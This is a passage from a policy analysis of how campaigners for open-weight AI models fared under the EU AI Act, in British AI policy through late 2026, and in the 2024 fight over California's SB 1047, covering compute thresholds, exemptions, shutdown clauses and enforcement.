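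Open developers, by contrast, complain that the exemption protects them too little. Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* says that the exemptions are "not blank cheques". A non-profit with no lawyer still needs a copyright policy if its model is large enough. But other rules protect small projects better than the open-source exemption does. The duties apply only to models supplied in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not for payment, so a purely non-commercial release may fall outside them. *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* (2025), a guide on Hugging Face's website, also mentions full or partial exemptions for models developed for research.

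People who adapt other developers' models have even less to fear. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, they take on a developer's duties only if they use more than a third of the original model's training compute, and then have to document only their own changes. For the 70-billion-parameter model, a third is:

6.3 × 10^24 / 3 = 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP

That is more than three times the most that Falcon's developers could have used to train their entire model in 2023, so hardly any hobbyist will come close to it.

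A more serious objection is that the exemption protects the public too little, because the 10^25 threshold misses dangerous models trained with less compute. Distillation makes this more likely, and the Commission can respond only by designating models one at a time. Many of the open image models that people use to make sexual images of real people are also far too small to be presumed a systemic risk. Legislators have since dealt with part of this problem by banning AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or explicit images of people without their consent. 高 (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, written for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, that the ban took effect on 2 December 2026. Article 2(12) does not exempt banned systems, so the ban covers open-source ones. It is less clear how far the ban applies to a general image model published only as weights.

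### The code of practice

Developers can show that they comply with the model rules by following a code of practice, whose three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary, but developers who don't sign have to explain what they do instead and should expect more questions from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. Exempt open-source developers have little use for the transparency chapter, but the copyright chapter is still relevant to them.

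Among the companies in the 2023 campaign, Mistral, Aleph Alpha and IBM signed the code, while Meta refused, PPC Land reported in July 2025. Meta therefore has neither the exemption nor the easier route to compliance that signing offers.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The model rules have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. It can now demand information, test models itself, order a developer to reduce risks or take a model off the market, and fine the developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported in July that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff.

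The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers. Developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions. The requests went to more than thirty companies, according to *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), an article on the Spanish technology site TIC's en la Web. Some requests concerned the safety of the most advanced models. Others concerned copyright and transparency, and went mainly to companies that had stayed out of voluntary talks with the AI Office or had not published a training summary.

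The requests about summaries matter to open developers because the exemption doesn't remove that duty. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the commissioner in charge, Henna Virkkunen, did not name the recipients, so the public can't tell how many of them publish open models. The duty may be hard to enforce against a company like Zhipu, since an exempt developer outside the EU doesn't need a representative there for the AI Office to contact.

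Companies that build on general-purpose models can now complain to the European Commission about the models' developers, through a channel described in the Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). As long as GLM-5 is exempt, a company that built on it could complain about a missing training summary but not about missing technical documentation.

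By autumn the main dispute was over how hard the Commission was trying to enforce the Act. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) describes criticism of the pace and resources of enforcement. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about their safety incidents. Uuk also reports that the Act's advisory forum elected Laura Lázaro Cabrera as one of its two chairs. She works for the European branch of the Center for Democracy and Technology, which defended open weights in Washington.

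The Digital Omnibus, a simplification package that the Commission proposed in November 2025, did not change the exemption for open models. The wording of Article 53(2) is the same in the amended version of July 2026. The package postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 for most systems and August 2028 for those built into products that other EU laws regulate. These dates also apply to open-source high-risk systems.

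Developers have a later compliance deadline, 2 August 2027, for models that were on the EU market before August 2025, including Llama 3.1, Mistral 7B and Kimi K2. They don't have to retrain a model if that is impossible or would be a disproportionate burden, but they must disclose and justify any gaps in their copyright policy and training summary.

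## Why Britain passed no law on frontier or open models

The British government ruled out new AI legislation on 29 March 2023, before most of the open-source campaign had begun. LAION wrote to the European Parliament a month later, and Sam Altman asked the US Senate for a licensing agency in May. The campaign therefore cannot have created the British policy, though it may have helped keep ministers from abandoning it. Ministers had reason to reconsider in February 2024, when the government conceded that binding rules would eventually be needed, and again that summer, when Labour won an election after promising such rules.

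### The 2023 white paper

*A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023) was a UK government white paper, a document that sets out policy, often before ministers introduce a bill. In it, ministers asked existing regulators to apply five principles to AI: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a way for people to contest decisions and get redress. The principles had no legal force, and ministers did not want a new AI regulator. They expected to make regulators "have due regard" to the principles later, but only if the voluntary approach did not work well enough.

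The government also chose to regulate uses of AI instead of the technology. Michelle Donelan, the science and technology secretary, gave the example of a chatbot, which poses very different risks when summarising an article than when giving medical advice. The law firm Walker Morris (2023) explained that the government planned to monitor large language models closely but thought it too early to regulate them specifically.

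The 2023 campaign did not originate Britain's light-touch approach to AI. The government had already announced it in a policy paper in July 2022 (Sanchez-Graells, 2023, *UK's 'pro-innovation approach' to AI regulation won't do*), four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. A researcher who measured only whether policy matched the campaigners' preferences would still give the campaign a high score, because Britain chose the approach that IBM and Jeremy Howard wanted.

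### Sunak and the Bletchley summit

Ministers became much more worried about advanced AI during 2023. In April they gave £100 million to a taskforce on foundation models, and in June Rishi Sunak, the prime minister, announced a global summit on AI safety. The government had about 20 people working on AI in February and more than 160 by the end of the year. Campaigners who thought such fears were exaggerated did not prevent ministers' growing concern, but that concern did not lead to a law.

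Sunak gave his reasons for not legislating yet in a speech at the Royal Society on 26 October 2023. "The UK's answer is not to rush to regulate," he said, asking how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. His alternative was an AI Safety Institute inside government to test new models (Sunak 2023, *Prime Minister's speech on AI*). He said that companies had already given Britain "privileged access" to their models, and that leading in safety would attract jobs and investment. He did not mention open models.

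The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Twenty-eight countries and the EU signed a declaration on the risks of advanced AI, and several leading companies agreed to let governments test their next models. Seven companies, including Meta, had published their safety policies beforehand at Donelan's request. The government also published a guide to good practice for developers of the most advanced models. One of its nine headings covered securing model weights, which fits poorly with open release, as does the similar duty in the AI Act.

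Open-source groups liked Sunak's refusal to legislate. Amanda Brock, who runs OpenUK, a British open-source organisation, said he was right not to rush and hoped Britain could avoid the mistakes of the AI Act, according to ITPro's *Rishi Sunak’s stance on AI goes against the demands of businesses*. She also asked him to work more closely with open developers. But the CBI, Britain's main business lobby, welcomed the same position on the day of the speech (CBI, 2023), so Sunak would have had influential support without the open-source groups.

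### The competition authority's review

Arguments for open models had more effect on officials who worried about monopoly. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces competition law, published its first review of foundation models in September 2023. The review found that the technology could help a few firms gain or entrench market power. The CMA wanted several developers to compete at the frontier, some with open models and some with closed ones, so that markets would work well.

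This gave the campaign an official British source for one of its main claims, that open models are good for competition. The law firm Cooley noted in *UK government sets out approach to AI regulation* that the CMA's next findings would be of particular interest because ministers were considering tests before open release. But the CMA was describing a healthy market, not choosing between open release and safety rules. A market with both open and closed models is compatible with a safety test for the strongest ones.

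### Evidence to the House of Lords

The fullest British debate on open models took place in an inquiry by the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, which opened in July 2023. The committee heard 41 expert witnesses, read more than 900 pages of written evidence, and published its conclusions in *Large language models and generative AI* on 2 February 2024. It used the term "open access" because people disagreed about what "open source" meant.

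Supporters of open models talked mainly about competition and scrutiny. Moez Draief of Mozilla.ai described a "virtuous circle" in which more people experiment with the technology. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face argued that openness makes models more transparent and lets a community improve them. Neil Lawrence, a Cambridge professor, recalled that open-source software had let Google compete with Microsoft in the early days of the internet.

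Ben Brooks of Stability AI made the most specific request, asking the government to make "open innovation and competition in AI an explicit policy objective". He said weak competition policy had left the world with "one search engine, two social media platforms and three cloud computing providers".

On the other side, Microsoft and Google said they generally supported open technology but thought powerful open language models were dangerous enough to need more safeguards. Both companies sell access to closed models, so they also had a commercial reason for this position. Getty Images, which licenses photographs and was suing Stability AI over copyright, warned against exempting open models from regulation. Ian Hogarth, who led the government's taskforce, said a harmful open model would be difficult to recall.

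Viscount Camrose, the minister for AI, told the committee that if open models could stay as they were, "we would be very much in favour of it". But he worried about what criminals and hostile states might do with the next generation. The US agency NTIA reasoned similarly later that year.

Andreessen Horowitz told the committee in written evidence that "speculative claims of AI risk" could help large AI companies establish a government-protected cartel. The firm also claimed, as Marc Andreessen did to the US Senate, that recent advances had resolved the "black box" problem. The committee evidently did not accept this, since it cited the difficulty of interpreting models as a reason for caution about using them in critical infrastructure.

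Meta's influence is harder to find. The committee cited the company's written evidence to support a general point about encouraging responsible innovation, and it quoted a Meta executive, Rob Sherman, on how language models could help people with impaired vision. It did not cite Meta's evidence in its chapter on open and closed models. Smaller companies and non-profits made the case for openness that the committee reported.

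### What the Lords concluded

The committee called the risk of regulatory capture "real and growing". It thought this could happen if companies lobbied for rules that suit them, or if officials without technical knowledge came to depend on a narrow group of private experts. Andreessen Horowitz had warned only about the large AI companies, but the committee thought both sides wanted favourable rules. Its examples of growing private influence included the AI Alliance as well as a forum led by Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic.

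The committee also examined Hogarth's position, because he had invested in AI companies before he took the job. It found no suggestion that his investments had affected policy, but it wanted ministers to publish more about how people in his position deal with conflicts of interest. It also recommended better technical training for officials, outside criticism of draft policies, and a check on how each new rule would affect competition.

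The committee declined to take a side on open models. It wanted ministers to review the security risks quickly and make sure that new rules would not "stifle low-risk open access model providers". That concern was limited to low-risk providers, and the committee also called for compulsory safety tests of high-risk, high-impact models because it thought it naïve to rely on a few companies' voluntary promises. Campaigners could welcome its complaint that the government had become too preoccupied with extreme risks, but a compulsory test for the strongest models was close to what many of them opposed.

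The committee recommended that the government make market competition "an explicit policy objective". Those are Brooks's words, and the committee quoted him on the page before, which is strong evidence that he shaped the recommendation. But it adopted only the part of his request that any small AI company could have supported. It left out "open innovation" and added that the objective did not mean backing open models at the expense of closed ones.

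### The government's replies of 2024

Four days after the Lords report, ministers published their response to comments on the white paper. The response, which like the white paper was titled *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, came too soon for the Lords report to have influenced it much. Ministers repeated that they would not rush to regulate, but predicted that every country would eventually need legislation on the most capable models. They said they would legislate only if voluntary measures and existing powers both proved inadequate and they could find a targeted rule that did not unduly hold back innovation and competition.

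The ministers then said such a law might cover only the few companies developing the most powerful general-purpose models. Officials would identify those models by training compute and capability tests. The campaign had fought compute thresholds in the United States. Ministers considered them a reasonable starting point but wanted to be able to change the figures quickly.

The British government was friendly towards open models but did not promise to exempt them. It wrote that open release had been beneficial overall and that it was working with open developers to "minimise any negative impacts on valuable open source activity". It also saw growing agreement on the need to explore testing the most powerful models, including open ones, before release. One of its questions for further work was whether certain capabilities should "trigger controls on open release".

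Donelan's formal reply to the committee followed in the spring (Donelan 2024):

| What the Lords committee wanted | What ministers replied |
|---|---|
| Make competition an explicit objective of AI policy | Competition matters, and a pending bill would give the CMA stronger powers |
| Keep competition in foundation models under review with the CMA | Agreed to keep working closely with the CMA |
| Do not stifle low-risk open models | Agreed; any new rules should avoid or minimise harm to open-source activity |
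| Stronger protection against regulatory capture | Pointed to existing rules on conflicts of interest at the AI Safety Institute |
| Compulsory safety tests for high-risk, high-impact models | Binding rules may be needed, but ministers would not rush to legislate |

Baroness Stowell, who chaired the committee, wrote back asking again for competition to become an explicit objective, according to Computer Weekly's *Lords say government must ‘go beyond’ current approach to LLMs*. Brooks's phrase appeared in a parliamentary report but not in government policy.

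### How much the campaign explains

Ministers openly gave other reasons not to legislate, including their wish to attract investment. Donelan wrote in the white paper that light regulation would encourage foreign AI companies to set up in Britain, and in November 2023 Microsoft announced that it would spend £2.5 billion on AI data centres there. The Institute for Government, a London research institute, also connected Sunak's reluctance to regulate with Britain's enthusiasm for AI's economic opportunities (Institute for Government).

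Ministers had a similar reason not to legislate in the makeup of Britain's AI industry. Of its roughly 3,170 companies, 60 percent were very small, and few were likely to build large language models. Most stood to gain more from cheap access to other companies' models than from a law that might delay them. The government also had few ways to make foreign developers cooperate. The AI Safety Institute could test closed models before release only because companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic let it.

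As an illustration, suppose there was a 97 percent chance that Sunak's government would leave office without a frontier AI law if nobody had campaigned for open models, and a 98 percent chance with the campaign. The campaign's share is:

1 − 0.97 / 0.98 ≈ 0.01, or about 1 percent

That is lower than the 3 percent estimated for Congress using similar figures. Two US senators had published a licensing plan, while British ministers had rejected legislation before the campaign could ask them to.

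The campaign probably had more effect on how ministers wrote about open models. They acknowledged working with open developers and promised to protect open-source activity, which those developers would have wanted. But they promised only to be careful, and they were considering controls on open release at the same time.

### Labour's promise of binding rules

Labour won the July 2024 general election on a manifesto that promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". This went further than Sunak's position, but both parties had the same small group of companies in mind. Labour did not single out open models for restriction or exemption, so the regulation would probably have covered Meta but not a volunteer project.

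Sir Patrick Vallance worked on AI policy under both the Conservative and Labour governments. He wrote a review for the Conservatives recommending a regulatory "sandbox", where companies could test AI products with regulators' help, and Donelan accepted the idea in the white paper. By November 2024 Vallance was Labour's science minister, and he answered for the government when peers debated the Lords report (Hansard's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024)).

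Labour did not keep its promise. *The Guardian* reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed a bill, partly to stay in step with the Trump administration. That June it reported a further delay while they planned a broader bill that would also cover copyright. Neither reason has much to do with the open-source campaign of 2023. The Trump administration favoured open models, but its general dislike of AI regulation was enough to make a British law awkward.

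Pressure for a law grew again in the autumn of 2026, after AI agents attacked government websites abroad and a researcher resigned from Anthropic with a warning about human extinction. In September the government rejected a legal "kill switch" for dangerous AI. Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), citing the BBC, reports that it did so because blocking a model in Britain would achieve little if the model remained available elsewhere. A few days later a spokesperson said that ministers "should not assume that the existing framework will always be sufficient", according to Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026).

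Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, was equally noncommittal. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, reports that he refused to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because it lacked the power and data centres to build it and its copyright law made it illegal to train a leading language model. A lawyer told Breese that this overstated the law. Developers who train on unlicensed material risk being sued by its owners, but they are not forbidden to train. Narayan also overlooks the main danger from abroad, since a foreign company can lawfully train a model elsewhere and anyone in Britain can then download it.

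Narayan acknowledged that problem on 12 October in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan 2026). He said Britain could not be "an isolated island" because "increasingly capable models are distributed openly", and he promised to legislate "wherever necessary".

British ministers were thus arguing against national regulation on the grounds that one country could not control open models. Campaigners in 2023 had argued that open models were safe enough, or useful enough, to leave alone, and few had given the ministers' reason. It is closer to the case Anderljung and colleagues made for licences.

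### The cyber security clause

Days after Narayan's speech, at the last main stage for amendments, the government unexpectedly added a clause to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which deals with attacks on essential services. In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) says the clause would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems and make them test their own models. Companies that refused could face sanctions. Smith opposes the clause and complains that Parliament would have only one real chance to debate it.

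The clause could affect open models through the companies that use them. If an energy supplier built a system on an open-weight model, the model's developer might count as a critical supplier and come under the same powers. A volunteer group could in theory become answerable to a foreign government because a power company had downloaded its model. GitHub had raised the same worry with EU legislators in 2022.

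Inspection powers would add less for open models than for closed ones, because the government can already download and test published weights without permission. Sanctions would also be hard to enforce against a Chinese developer with no business in Britain. The government would have more success ordering the energy supplier to stop using the model.

### The Commons committee and irreversible release

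On 18 November the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee asked for much more. Its *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identifies ten gaps in Britain's protection against advanced AI and recommends measures to close each one. Among other gaps, it found no legal right to examine models, no duty to report incidents and no power to halt a model's deployment. The AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) is not a regulator, and the committee noted that companies' voluntary cooperation does not guarantee the institute early access.

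One of the ten covers "irreversible release", such as the publication of weights, for which the committee wanted stronger safeguards. It was particularly concerned that Chinese open-weight models, which are cheap and easy to adopt, could become embedded throughout the British economy before anyone understood their risks. The Lords committee of 2024 had mostly discussed open models as a way to increase competition. The MPs still wanted Britain to adopt AI widely, but they treated the spread of open models mainly as a safety problem.

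The committee also wanted developers to produce evidence of safety before release. Together with a power to stop deployment, this would come close to the frontier licensing that the 2023 campaign opposed. Enforcement would be difficult, because most of the leading models, open and closed, come from American and Chinese companies, which the committee acknowledged are outside Britain's jurisdiction. Britain could set conditions for companies that host or sell an open model in the country, but it could not stop a developer in Hangzhou from posting the weights online.

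### Why the government still says no

At the end of November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, revealed that attackers had hit the Department for Work and Pensions, probably with the help of AI. He responded with four principles, including human control and independent verification, but did not commit to new laws (Khan 2026, *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI*). The head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, then called for testing before release to become normal.

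Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected an AI law on 6 December. Constantin (2026) reports in *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models* that he told the BBC no single country could pass such a law, and that Britain might lose access to the most advanced models if it tried. Officials also feared that the AI Security Institute could lose its early access to American systems if Britain created a new regulator. Taylor (2026) writes in *The UK's AI Security Institute* that the institute is balancing that access against growing calls for regulation.

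The fear has some basis. Smith cites research by the think tank GovAI, which found that developers delayed or withheld 7 percent of model releases in Britain and 11 percent in the EU, compared with the United States. But Britain has no frontier AI law, so something else must explain its 7 percent. Even if the AI Act explains the whole difference between Britain and the EU, it affected only about 4 percent of releases. Britain is a smaller market than the EU, however, so companies might find it easier to leave.

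Avoiding a law does not guarantee access either. In June 2026, a US Commerce Department order to Anthropic cut Britain off from two leading models. Open-weight models offer some protection against this, but the strongest are now mostly Chinese, which worried the MPs.

Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons committee, disagrees with Reynolds and argues that Parliament can still set terms for AI sold in Britain. The committee and the government also want an international agreement. Burnham plans to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to develop a global code on AI, and the committee is collecting evidence on a possible convention that year. An agreement on open release would have little effect without China, which belongs to the G20.

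## From the 2023 campaign to the fight over California's SB 1047

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced Senate Bill 1047. It would have required developers of the largest AI models to test them for catastrophic dangers, and would have let the state sue developers whose carelessness led to harm. Both houses of the California legislature passed the bill in late August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

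Many of the people who had campaigned for open models in 2023 fought SB 1047. In Congress they had faced only an outline of legislation, but this bill had the votes to pass and would have applied to Meta, Google and OpenAI in their home state. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* lists twelve versions of the bill, so anyone can check which objections were followed by changes to the text.

### What the bill required

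The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models whose training used more than 10^26 FLOP and cost more than $100 million in computing power. No open model was that large. Llama 3.1 405B, the largest that Meta had published, used a little over a third of the 10^26 FLOP threshold.

Before training such a model, a developer would have to protect it against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down, and write a safety plan. The developer would have to follow the plan and publish a redacted copy. Before release, it would have to check whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. It could not release the model if that risk was unreasonable. Outside auditors would check compliance every year from 2026, and developers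 would have 72 hours to report safety incidents to the state's attorney general.

Under SB 1047, developers did not need approval to release a model, so the bill was not a form of frontier licensing. Developers judged the risk themselves, and the attorney general could sue those who had not taken reasonable care. A violation could lead to a fine only if it caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. Fines could reach 10 percent of the cost of the training compute for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones, or $10 million and $30 million for a model whose training compute cost $100 million. A court could also award damages.

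### Why open developers objected

The shutdown duty caused the most alarm. As introduced, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) defined a full shutdown as stopping a model, "including all copies and derivative models", on all computers in the possession of "a person", without specifying which person. The AI Alliance, which IBM and Meta had launched in 2023, assumed that it meant anyone. In a statement quoted in Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024), the Alliance pointed out that developers lose control of a model once others have downloaded it. If the Alliance was right about the wording, nobody could lawfully have published the weights of a covered model.

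Open developers also objected to being held responsible for what other people did with their models. Mark Surman, Mozilla's president, compared this responsibility to a rule against producing raw materials that might go into something dangerous, according to Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California’s AI bill*. A company with a closed model can refuse to fine-tune it for a suspicious customer, but the publisher of an open model doesn't know who uses it.

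Even legislators who supported the bill saw a problem here. Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on 18 June, cited a leaked estimate that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens. OpenAI's own guidance suggested that fine-tuning began to change a model's behaviour after 50 to 100 examples, or about 200,000 tokens:

13 × 10^12 / (2 × 10^5) = 6.5 × 10^7

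A user could therefore change the model with one 65-millionth of the data used to train it. The original developer would have been responsible for copies that others fine-tuned with up to 3 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly a third of the compute used in the original training. The committee doubted that any developer could guarantee safety across that range of changes.

Supporters of the bill could reply that this was a reason to have the duty, because if a stranger can cheaply turn a model into a weapon, its developer should find out before publishing weights that nobody can withdraw. Jeremy Howard had anticipated the conflict in 2023, when he argued that requiring developers to guarantee safety would in practice prevent open release.

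### What the amendments changed

Wiener and the Assembly committees answered several of these objections between June and August:

| Subject | As introduced, February | June and July | Final text, August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Above 10^26 FLOP, or of similar performance | Above 10^26 FLOP and $100 million | Above 10^26 FLOP and $100 million |
| Shutdown | All copies and derivatives held by "a person" | The model, and derivatives that the developer controls | Only models and derivatives that the developer controls |
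| Fine-tuning that makes someone a developer | No threshold | At least 3 × 10^25 FLOP | At least 3 × 10^25 FLOP and more than $10 million |
| Regulator | New Frontier Model Division | The Division, under a new five-member board | No Division; a nine-member board and an existing agency |
| Developer's declaration of compliance | Under penalty of perjury | Under penalty of perjury | No mention of perjury |

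The shutdown clause took three attempts to draft. On 5 June Wiener exempted models that people had obtained under a standard licence from the clause, which would include most open releases. MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* connects this change to fears that only closed models could comply. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *SB 1047 Is Weakened* that the bill had always meant this. The California Chamber of Commerce found the exemption hard to interpret, so the Assembly committee wrote a shorter definition. The new definition limited the shutdown duty to derivatives "controlled by a developer", but left those words out of the line about the original model.

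Andreessen Horowitz was right that the wording had a gap, but the gap mattered less than the firm suggested. The bill counted even an unmodified copy as a derivative, so a copy on a stranger's computer was already outside the duty. The August text added the missing words anyway.

The $10 million threshold for fine-tuning would have had little immediate effect. If 10^26 FLOP costs $100 million, then 3 × 10^25 FLOP costs $30 million, so almost anyone below the dollar threshold would already have been below the compute threshold. The dollar threshold would have mattered more later, because from 2027 a state agency could have lowered the compute threshold, while only the legislature could have lowered the dollar threshold. This addressed small developers' worry, held since 2023, that officials would start with a high threshold and then reduce it.

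The same amendment seems to have introduced a mistake. In the final text, a fine-tuned copy counted as a derivative only if the fine-tuning had cost more than $10 million. Read literally, the definition excluded a copy whose safeguards someone had spent $1,000 to remove, although cheap modifications of this kind were among the main dangers of open release. The developer still had to assess the risks of fine-tuning before release, so a court might have read the definition more broadly.

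Legislators only partly removed the new regulator. They cut the Frontier Model Division, along with its power to charge developers fees, and gave its most important work to the existing Government Operations Agency. But they kept the Board of Frontier Models, which would have had to approve the agency's rules, and expanded it from five members to nine, with one seat for a member of the open-source community.

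One change went against the campaign. The February bill counted a harm only if it would be "significantly more difficult to cause without access to a covered model". This is close to the marginal risk test, and Wiener introduced the bill 20 days before the best-known academic paper on that test appeared. In June the Assembly committee objected that a robot that stabbed people might escape the law because its maker could have used a knife. The committee replaced the general comparison with an exception for harmful information that was already public. The final text narrowed this exception to information that an ordinary person could reasonably find, and added another for harms the model had not materially contributed to.

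### Familiar people and arguments

Much of the 2023 campaign also opposed SB 1047. *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* (Goldman, 2024) names Andrew Ng and Meta's Yann LeCun among the critics. *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (The Markup, 2024) reports that Meta told lawmakers the bill would "deter AI innovation in California". After the veto, Ng's *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source* thanked LeCun, Clement Delangue of Hugging Face and Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz, among others, and credited Casado with organising much of the opposition. All three had lobbied Congress in 2023. Ng was praising his own side, so his account is better evidence of who took part than of how much they mattered.

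Mozilla was again more open to regulation than its allies. It worked with Wiener on the bill but still thought the bill would harm open developers, according to LexisNexis' *Controversial California AI safety bill*. Surman told Roll Call that Mozilla wanted AI regulation and that California could lead in designing it. This difference among the opponents mattered after the veto.

The fullest statement of the investors' case is a letter from Andreessen Horowitz (2024) to Wiener, dated 2 August. Jaikumar Ramaswamy, the firm's chief legal officer, signed it. Many of its arguments date from 2023:

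| Argument in 2023 | In the August 2024 letter |
|---|---|
| A compute threshold is too hard to enforce | The threshold is arbitrary and will soon catch start-ups |
| Safety rules help incumbents | Large companies have "armies of lawyers" and start-ups do not |
| Governments should regulate uses, not development | Existing law already punishes cyberattacks and bioweapons |
| China could dominate AI | Chinese companies are "rapidly catching up" |
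| Researchers have solved the "black box" problem | Not repeated |

The firm had dropped its worst argument from 2023, and most of its new arguments were legal. Ramaswamy argued that the bill burdened trade between states, applied to developers with no connection to California, and was too vague to follow. On the benefits of open models, he cited the comment his firm had sent to NTIA that March.

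He also misread several provisions. He wrote that three existing models, including Llama 3.1 405B, exceeded the limit of 3 × 10^25 FLOP. But that limit applied to fine-tuning a model large enough to be covered already, and nobody had published one. He wrote that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would be subject to the law. In fact, the main duties fell on "developers", a term that excluded people who made small changes to someone else's model. As evidence that start-ups routinely spend more than $100 million on training, he cited start-ups that had raised more than that from investors, which doesn't show that they spent it on training.

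His comparison with the export controls of the 1990s was better. Those controls restricted "supercomputers" less powerful than a modern phone, and a FLOP threshold can become just as outdated. The $100 million minimum would have slowed this, because as computing power got cheaper, a model that used 10^26 FLOP but cost $60 million would have been exempt.

Many changes nevertheless followed his criticisms. Within three weeks the bill no longer included the perjury clause, the Division or an advisory committee on open-source AI that he feared would only add burdens. The amended bill replaced "reasonable assurance", which he had called undefined, with "reasonable care", a familiar standard in American courts. He had also warned that competitors could use public-records requests to get confidential safety plans, and the final text exempts those plans from the records law. The bill kept compulsory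 audits and duties on developers, which were closer to his central complaint.

### New allies

In 2023 Andreessen Horowitz had mostly written statements for federal officials. In 2024 it hired lobbyists in Sacramento, the state capital, where trade associations such as TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce were already working against the bill. Y Combinator, which funds and trains new companies, also organised a letter against the bill that roughly 140 start-ups signed, according to Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California’s AI safety bill*. Few of these start-ups could have afforded to train a covered model, but many built products on larger companies' models.

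Members of Congress also intervened. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, wrote to Wiener on 7 August, noting that she rarely gave her views on state legislation (House Science Committee Democrats (2024)). Eight days later, she and seven other California Democrats asked Newsom to veto the bill, arguing that developers could not fully control what users did with open software. Lofgren's committee had heard Delangue make the case for open models in June 2023, but this is weak evidence that he influenced her, since she had many other sources.

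The members also complained that the bill relied on federal testing standards that did not exist yet. Supporters replied in *Setting the Record Straight* that the bill did not require developers to follow federal guidance, and that federal officials had published some in July. They were right about the August text, which required developers only to "consider" the guidance. The February version had required them to implement all of it, and some of the fiercest arguments that summer were about wording that Wiener had already changed.

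KQED's *Pelosi Blasts California AI Bill Heading to Newsom’s Desk as ‘Ill-Informed’* reports that Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, called the bill "ill-informed" in a statement. She cited the eight House Democrats and Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who opposed the bill. *Lies and deception*, Lovely's very critical account of the campaign against the bill, says OpenAI then cited Pelosi and the House members in its own letter of opposition. The objections were thus less independent than they looked, because some opponents were citing others.

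OpenAI's opposition was the biggest change from 2023, when Sam Altman had asked the Senate for a licensing agency. OpenAI now said that Washington, not the states, should regulate frontier safety. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reports that Google also opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it. Two of the three leading closed developers thus fought a bill that would have cost all three money, which weakens the claim that safety rules were a plot by closed developers to shut out open ones. Anthropic's support fits the claim better, though it came only after the company had asked for changes that weakened the bill.

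### Jail and the end of open source

Y Combinator's letter warned that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". Wiener replied on 1 July in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024); a16z is Andreessen Horowitz. Lovely calls the jail claim flatly untrue.

The claim exaggerated a real provision. Until August, the bill required a senior officer to declare under penalty of perjury that the company had complied. But perjury requires wilfully stating something known to be false, so an honest failure to foresee misuse would not qualify. Ramaswamy conceded in his letter that Wiener was "generally correct" about this, but argued that the declaration was still frightening because an officer had to describe the size of risks that nobody knew how to measure. Ng made a similar argument in *California’s Proposed AI Safety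 Law Puts Developers at Risk*, asking how developers could swear that they had met requirements on which experts disagreed.

The August amendments removed the perjury clause. Calvin wrote in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that they left the bill with no new criminal liability. He worked for one of the bill's sponsors, but his account matches the final text. Existing laws against filing false documents with the state would still have applied. Even an opponent of the bill granted, in From the New World's *The Endgame of California's Anti-AI Bill*, that the criminal provisions had improved, though he thought the remaining fines could bankrupt an individual or a small company. The fines were based on the cost of training a model that had cost at least $100 million, so few individuals were at risk.

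The claim that the bill would destroy open source is harder to judge. In September the AI Alliance still argued that it would burden open developers and make start-ups more dependent on closed models. But no model available for download in August 2024 met the threshold, and people who ran, studied or cheaply fine-tuned a model would not have had a developer's duties. The Assembly committee was therefore right to tell the open-source community that the models it downloaded would not contain a kill switch.

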